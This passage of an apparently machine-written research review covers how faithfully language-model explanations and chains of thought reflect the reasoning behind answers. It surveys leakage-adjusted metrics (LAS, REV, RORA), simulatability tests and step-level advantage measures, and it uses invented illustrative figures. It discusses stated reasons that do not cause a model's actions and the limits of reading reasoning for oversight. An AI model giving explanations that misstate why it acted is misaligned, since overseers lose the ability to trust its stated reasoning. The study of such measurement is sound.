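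If the answer doesn't change, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have another way to reach the answer, or the sentence may have played no part. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds on faithfulness, assuming the recorded changes come from the intended edit.

### Answers that need an unwritten step

A model may prefer an answer early because it made a good guess. Correctly answering a question that requires an intermediate fact is better evidence of implicit reasoning, if the model has to answer immediately. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of naming the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. The model has to get from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon without writing anything down.

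Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such questions when they required two facts and 34% when they required three. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%. If each fact had the same independent chance of success, a score of 60% on two facts would imply about 46% on three, and 31% would imply about 17%. Both models scored lower than that, so combining more facts without writing seems to be harder in itself, although the three-fact questions may also have used more obscure facts.

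A model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because her name often appeared near that country's in its training data, or because the country is a common answer. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

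*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Suppose a model is trained on the fact that an invented person lives in Japan, and it then names the yen as that person's currency without writing anything first. It can't have memorised a link between the person and the yen, so it must have combined the new fact with one from its earlier training.

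Without written reasoning, models can often combine facts they know to answer a question, but they also often fail to. *Omanic* (2026) tested models on multi-step questions and also asked about each step separately. Even when a model answered every step correctly, its accuracy on the full question without written reasoning averaged only about 60%.

Part of the difficulty may come from the model's structure. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, notes that implicit reasoning in a standard model has to fit within a fixed number of layers. A written chain of reasoning avoids this limit. The survey also cautions that findings from controlled experiments on how small models learn implicit reasoning may not apply to large models.

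The questions with invented facts are the best evidence here that a model carried out a reasoning step it did not write, but they don't show how. One proposal is that the model retrieves the first fact in earlier layers and the second in later ones, an assumption that *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tests. The logit lens and δ results are evidence only of an early answer, because neither method tests for the intermediate fact. For the Tesla question, a researcher could look for the hidden state that represents 86 and replace it with the one for 79. If the model then answered "gold", the experiment would have identified a step in its reasoning.

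## What partial reliance means for judging explanations

Many evaluations score an explanation by how much it improves a model's accuracy, so the score depends on how well the model answers without it. Suppose two task models answer the snack question three times: with no explanation, with a true contrast, and with a bare statement of the answer. The table gives the probability that each model assigns to "raisins" in each case (all figures are invented).

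| Invented model | No explanation | "Peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet" | "The answer is raisins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The same contrast adds 0.40 for model A but only 0.01 for model B. Model B has almost no room to improve, whether or not it reasons implicitly. This also helps explain why Paranjape and colleagues' explanations added less after fine-tuning. The bare statement gives no reason, yet it scores higher than the contrast with both models, which is the problem of label leakage.

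A gain of 0.01 correctly measures how much the contrast helps model B. It is misleading only if someone uses it to grade the explanation or to judge how closely B would follow a different one.

### Adjusting for leaked answers

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* proposes a score, LAS, that tries to correct for both problems. It measures how well an observer, called the simulator, can predict the task model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The simulator is usually a T5-Base model standing in for a person. The procedure has four steps:

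1. Train the simulator on the task model's outputs, sometimes hiding the question and sometimes the explanation, so that it learns to use each.
2. For each question, check whether the simulator predicts the output from the question alone, and whether it does so from the question and explanation together. The item scores 1 if only the second prediction is right, −1 if only the first is, and 0 otherwise.
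3. Check whether the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. If so, the explanation counts as leaking.
4. Average the item scores within the leaking group and within the non-leaking group, then take the plain average of the two results.

In an invented set of 100 explanations, 80 leak and 20 don't.

| Group | Items | Simulator accuracy, question only (%) | With explanation (%) | Change in points |
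|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 75 | 97.5 | +22.5 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 50 | 40 | −10 |

Across all 100 items, accuracy rises from 70% to 86%, a gain of 16 points. LAS is (22.5 − 10)/2, or 6.25 points, because the 20 non-leaking explanations count as much as the 80 leaking ones. This equal weighting also makes the score sensitive to small groups. One more correct prediction raises LAS by 2.5 points in the non-leaking group but by about 0.6 in the leaking group.

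Real explanations leak at least as often as these. By the simulator's test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leaked. The paper does not treat leaking as a fault in itself, since a self-contained explanation can lead a reader to the answer through its reasons. But the test in step 3 can't distinguish such an explanation from one that just states the answer, such as "the answer is raisins".

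The adjustment can change the ranking considerably. On CoS-E, the explanations a T5 model wrote for its own answers made those answers easier to predict than human explanations did (92.3% against 90.1%). But their LAS was −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations. Another system, which wrote an explanation for every option before choosing one, scored 10.3.

The researchers checked the simulator by making predictions themselves for 600 items. They agreed with it about leakage on 78% of the items, but agreed less about which explanations helped. Of the 159 explanations that corrected the simulator's prediction, only 50 also corrected the human prediction, and 104 made no difference to it. The paper suggests that people could often predict the answer from the question alone when T5 could not. A human observer's own knowledge can therefore hide the value of an explanation, just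 as a task model's can.

LAS also leaves some leakage uncorrected, because an explanation in the leaking group still gets credit for giving the answer away. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested LAS on ECQA with sentences that only stated the answer, such as "The answer is Rio de Janeiro". These sentences scored 0.506, higher than the human explanations at 0.365. On StrategyQA, LAS could not be computed for such sentences, because they all leaked and the non-leaking group was empty.

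### Scoring only the new information

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, measure how much an explanation adds to a sentence that merely combines the question with its answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, this vacuous sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". They train one evaluating model to predict the answer y from the vacuous sentence b, and another to predict it from b and the explanation r:

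REV = log P(y | r, b) − log P(y | b)

Suppose the first evaluator gives "raisins" a probability of 0.60. If the explanation raises this to 0.90, REV is 0.41 (with natural logarithms). If the explanation only repeats the vacuous sentence, REV is about zero. If it supports "peanuts" and lowers the probability of "raisins" to 0.20, REV is −1.10.

Because REV uses probabilities, it can detect small effects of an explanation that don't change the prediction. Chen and colleagues compared measures on 250 explanations that GPT-3 had written for correct answers. Of these, 56% scored zero on LAS and 60% scored zero on Wiegreffe and colleagues' accuracy-based measure. A zero on either could mean that the explanation was useless or that the evaluator would have got the answer right without it. People also judged whether each explanation supported the answer, and their judgements matched whether REV was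 positive in 80% of cases.

REV is unreliable when the evaluator can already get the answer from the vacuous sentence. If the first evaluator gives "raisins" a probability of 0.98, no explanation can score above 0.02. This may partly explain why human explanations averaged only 0.08 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.79 on ECQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI average to the dataset's formulaic explanations, but their published vacuous sentence for e-SNLI states that one fact "indicates" another, which nearly reveals the label "entailment".

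RORA tries to make the evaluator ignore the leaking words instead. It begins with a very simple model that predicts the answer from the explanation alone, and identifies the words that most influence this model. A second model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, while the correct answer to the question stays the same. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", but the evaluator still has to answer "true". Jiang and colleagues train the evaluator to do equally well on all the versions, which discourages it from using the rewritten words. The score is then

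RORA = log P(y | x, r) − log P(y | x)

where x is the question. Simply deleting the leaking words does not work, because the grammar around a gap can reveal what was there. A blank before a main verb, for example, was probably a negation.

The table gives scores on StrategyQA. The measures use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Measure | Human-written facts | Same facts plus the answer | Question restated with its answer | Answer only |
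|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only RORA ranks both sets containing real facts above the two that contain none. It also matched human ratings of individual explanations better than REV did (a correlation of 0.36 against 0.05), although 0.36 is modest. In the REV paper's comparison on ECQA, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as people did. The two results may differ because the answer to a yes-or-no question is much easier to infer from the vacuous sentence.

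RORA depends on the simple model learning shortcuts and not reasons. Jiang and colleagues choose a small, weakly trained model for this purpose, but a word can be both a reason and a good clue to the label. If "cannot" usually appears in explanations for "false", RORA may train the evaluator to ignore the word even where it expresses the decisive fact.

More importantly for partial reliance, RORA still subtracts what the evaluator can predict from the question alone. If the evaluator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.97 without an explanation, the explanation can't score more than 0.03. The choice of evaluator had a large effect. Replacing T5-Base with DeBERTa, another language model, raised the score of the human-written facts from 0.115 to 0.381 and reduced the ratio of GPT-4's score to theirs from about 2.5 to 1.2.

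Neither REV nor RORA measures whether an explanation is true. REV can also give a high score to an explanation that supports a wrong answer well. When Chen and colleagues applied REV to chains of thought, those from LaMDA, an older Google model, averaged 0.99 and those from GPT-3 averaged 0.92, even though LaMDA answered only 59% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 77%.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

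A more capable simulator does not solve these problems. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that language models acting as simulators can ignore explanations and predict from what they already know about the task. Anonymising the task presumably prevents this, but it also means an explanation can gain more by leaking the predicted class. In the anonymised setting, an "explanation" that only named the predicted class beat every real explanation method the paper tested.

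*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reduces the risk of leakage by testing only explanations made up of input features, which excludes the free text discussed here. Free-text explanations can be tested by predicting the model's answer to a different question. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a predictor sees the original question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to an altered question, with and without the model's explanation. An explanation that only repeats the original answer doesn't help, because the predictor has already seen that answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using both people and language models as predictors.

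In the snack example, the altered question might ask for a saltier snack. An explanation based on taste suggests the model will now choose peanuts. But a predictor who assumes the model is competent would expect this anyway, so even an accurate explanation may add nothing. Altered questions are most informative when the predictor would not expect the model's behavior from its answer alone.

### Validity and usefulness to people

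Human ratings don't depend on one evaluating model, but they measure something else. Kunz and colleagues rated explanations from their two versions of GPT-2 on 200 questions per dataset. On ECQA, they judged the reasoning valid 28.5% of the time for single-task explanations and 10.7% for multi-task ones. Yet the classifiers trained further on each kind were about equally accurate, at 46.0% and 46.8%.

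One question asks how an archaeologist felt about artifacts he knew were fake, with "painful memories" as a wrong candidate. The single-task model gave the reasonable explanation that painful memories are not a feeling. The multi-task model generated the claim that a person afraid of being embarrassed is called a bad person. Kunz and colleagues suggest that even such nonsense may help, because words like "embarrassed" hint at other answers. The classifier may also have made little use of the content, since the one trained only on multi-task explanations gained just a point when given human ones. Giving each classifier explanations written for other questions would help distinguish these possibilities.

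The gap is even larger for human explanations. The raters found valid reasoning in only 49% of them, although a classifier trained and tested with human explanations reached 94.5%. Telltale wording in some of them can help a classifier without giving a person any reason to accept the answer. However, the three raters agreed poorly on validity (an alpha of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the 49% is imprecise.

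People don't reliably give lower ratings to explanations that leak the answer. When crowd workers rated explanations for *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer. The paper's LAS metric had little relation to the ratings.

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations helped people answer questions correctly. People answered a question, read an explanation from GPT-3 or one of two T5 models, and answered again. The researchers labelled an explanation "useful" if the majority answer of five people changed from wrong to right, "unsure" if it was right both times, and "not useful" if it was wrong the second time.

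| Dataset | Useful (%) | Unsure (%) | Not useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 17.8 | 47.2 | 35.0 |
| OpenbookQA | 15.3 | 29.9 | 54.9 |

The "unsure" cases have the same problem as model B, because people who already know the answer can't show whether an explanation would have helped them. The "not useful" cases combine people who were wrong throughout with people whom the explanation misled. On StrategyQA, 65% of the final answers were right, but the share of initial answers that were right could have been anywhere from 47% to 82%. We therefore can't tell from the published shares whether the explanations did more good than harm.

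Usefulness had almost no association with whether the model had answered correctly. T5-Large was the most accurate of the three models on StrategyQA but had the smallest share of useful explanations (15.1%, compared with 20.3% for GPT-3). Useful explanations were not always true. In one example, the question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The explanation dated the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but still led people to the correct answer, "yes".

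Joshi and colleagues also gave people new questions related to the original one and found that the useful explanations helped with these too. Their success on the new questions is better evidence that people learned something from an explanation, because they could not always answer by copying the original conclusion.

### Steps that look important

For longer chains of thought, an evaluator may want to know which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compare judges' opinions with a measure that they call a step's advantage:

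advantage = P(original answer | earlier steps and this step) − P(original answer | earlier steps)

They estimate each probability by having the model continue from that point 50 times. This is similar to the resampling described earlier, but the comparison includes all the model's possible next steps, even those that make the same claim. A step counts as consequential if it probably changes the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points.

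In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included a remark that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and a later remark that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first had no effect, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%, even though the two remarks look equally important.

The main test used Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, on mathematics problems. Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set were consequential. Language models read the reasoning and estimated each step's advantage, and the researchers scored how well the rankings put consequential steps first. Because the true advantages could only be estimated with noise, they also calculated a realistic maximum score. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored one ninth of that maximum.

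Judges trained for the task did better, but mainly on chains that ended in a wrong answer. They scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those chains, about half the maximum of roughly 0.6. They scored only 0.065 to 0.10 on chains that ended correctly, where the maximum was 0.51 to 0.64. A random ranking would score around 0.02. The advantage on wrong answers may be partly superficial, since the consequential step in those chains was often the one that stated the answer.

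This is strong evidence against using a judge's impression to find the steps that changed an outcome, but weaker evidence that the text misdescribes the reasoning. A judge reads one attempt, whereas a step's advantage also depends on what the model would have written in other attempts. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. A step that works out part of the expression may be necessary but still have zero advantage, because the model would have done the same work in any continuation.

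The same point limits what their other results show. They asked Qwen3-1.7B, now with thinking on, to judge who was in the wrong in 100 personal disputes. At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses without a hint and 15% of responses when the prompt suggested an answer. A chain can therefore pass a test of verbalisation by mentioning the hint even if none of its steps changes the likely outcome. But the model may still need to write an argument for the hinted answer, and if it writes one every time, no single step will have much advantage.

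Du and colleagues also found that 61% of responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards with thinking mode, compared with 24% without it. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. However, they measured the probability of answering correctly after writing the rest of the reasoning, so the model may have depended on that reasoning in every attempt. Making it answer immediately would show how often it already had the solution.

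### Competing conclusions

One response is to treat an explanation as an account of the model's reasoning only if the answer depends on it. Kunz and colleagues strongly advise against using generated explanations as evidence of how a model made a prediction, because there is little evidence of a causal connection between the two. This is a sensible default for an overseer who wants to know why a model acted. If changing the stated reason would have left the action unchanged, the text alone is no evidence that the reason produced the action.

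But a rule that rejects every explanation with low reliance would also reject some accurate ones. Tutek and colleagues' unlearning results suggest that models sometimes use the facts in a chain without needing to read them there. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supports this more favourable view, arguing that models' explanations of themselves can help others predict what the models will do. If we judge explanations this way, we can credit one for correct predictions even if the model would have given the same answer without writing it. Prediction is a stricter test than plausibility, since a convincing explanation can imply the wrong answer to the next question.

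However, correctly predicting a model's behavior doesn't establish its cause. A model that associates "sweeter" with raisins and "saltier" with peanuts would behave as its explanation about taste implies, at least on those questions. An explanation's usefulness to people is even weaker evidence, as the Al Capone example shows. An explanation that teaches someone a true fact has value, but a developer who reports only this value hasn't shown that the explanation describes the model.

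Another option is a strict pipeline, in which the system predicts the answer from the explanation alone. This may lower accuracy, since the explanation-only models were less accurate without the question even when people had written the explanations. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* found no significant loss of accuracy in its explaining models, but those models still had the question as input, so the result doesn't show that a strict pipeline would be as accurate. Even in a strict pipeline, the explaining model may compute the answer before it generates the explanation.

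The downside of making a model rely on its explanation probably depends on the task. On tasks where the model had made little use of its chain of thought, Yu and colleagues increased both accuracy and reliance by training it on good examples of reasoning. When a model can already answer almost every question without an explanation, forcing it to use one does little for accuracy. Developers would then need another reason to accept the restriction, such as needing to inspect or correct the reasoning before the system acts.

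### What an evaluation needs to report

Researchers need more than a single score to support whichever conclusion they prefer. They need to report the context-only baseline, because a one-point gain means something different at 55% accuracy than at 97%. They also need to specify the edit and include a harmless edit as a control.

Researchers should report the share of individual answers that change along with the change in accuracy, ideally with the results for each question so that others can calculate the measures they prefer. They should also identify the task model, how it was trained, and where the explanations came from in training and testing. If a separate simulator or evaluator produces the score, they should describe it in the same way and report a baseline for it.

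Suppose that model B answers 97% of a set of snack-like questions correctly without explanations and 98% with true ones. Reversing the explanations changes 22% of its answers, while reordering their clauses changes 2% (these figures are also invented). The one-point gain suggests that B hardly needs the explanations, but the 20-point difference between the edits shows that a false explanation can often change an answer that B would get right without it. This would be unsurprising if B's developers had trained it only on correct explanations. The next step would be to test whether training on a mixture of sound and unsound explanations makes B more selective about which ones it follows.
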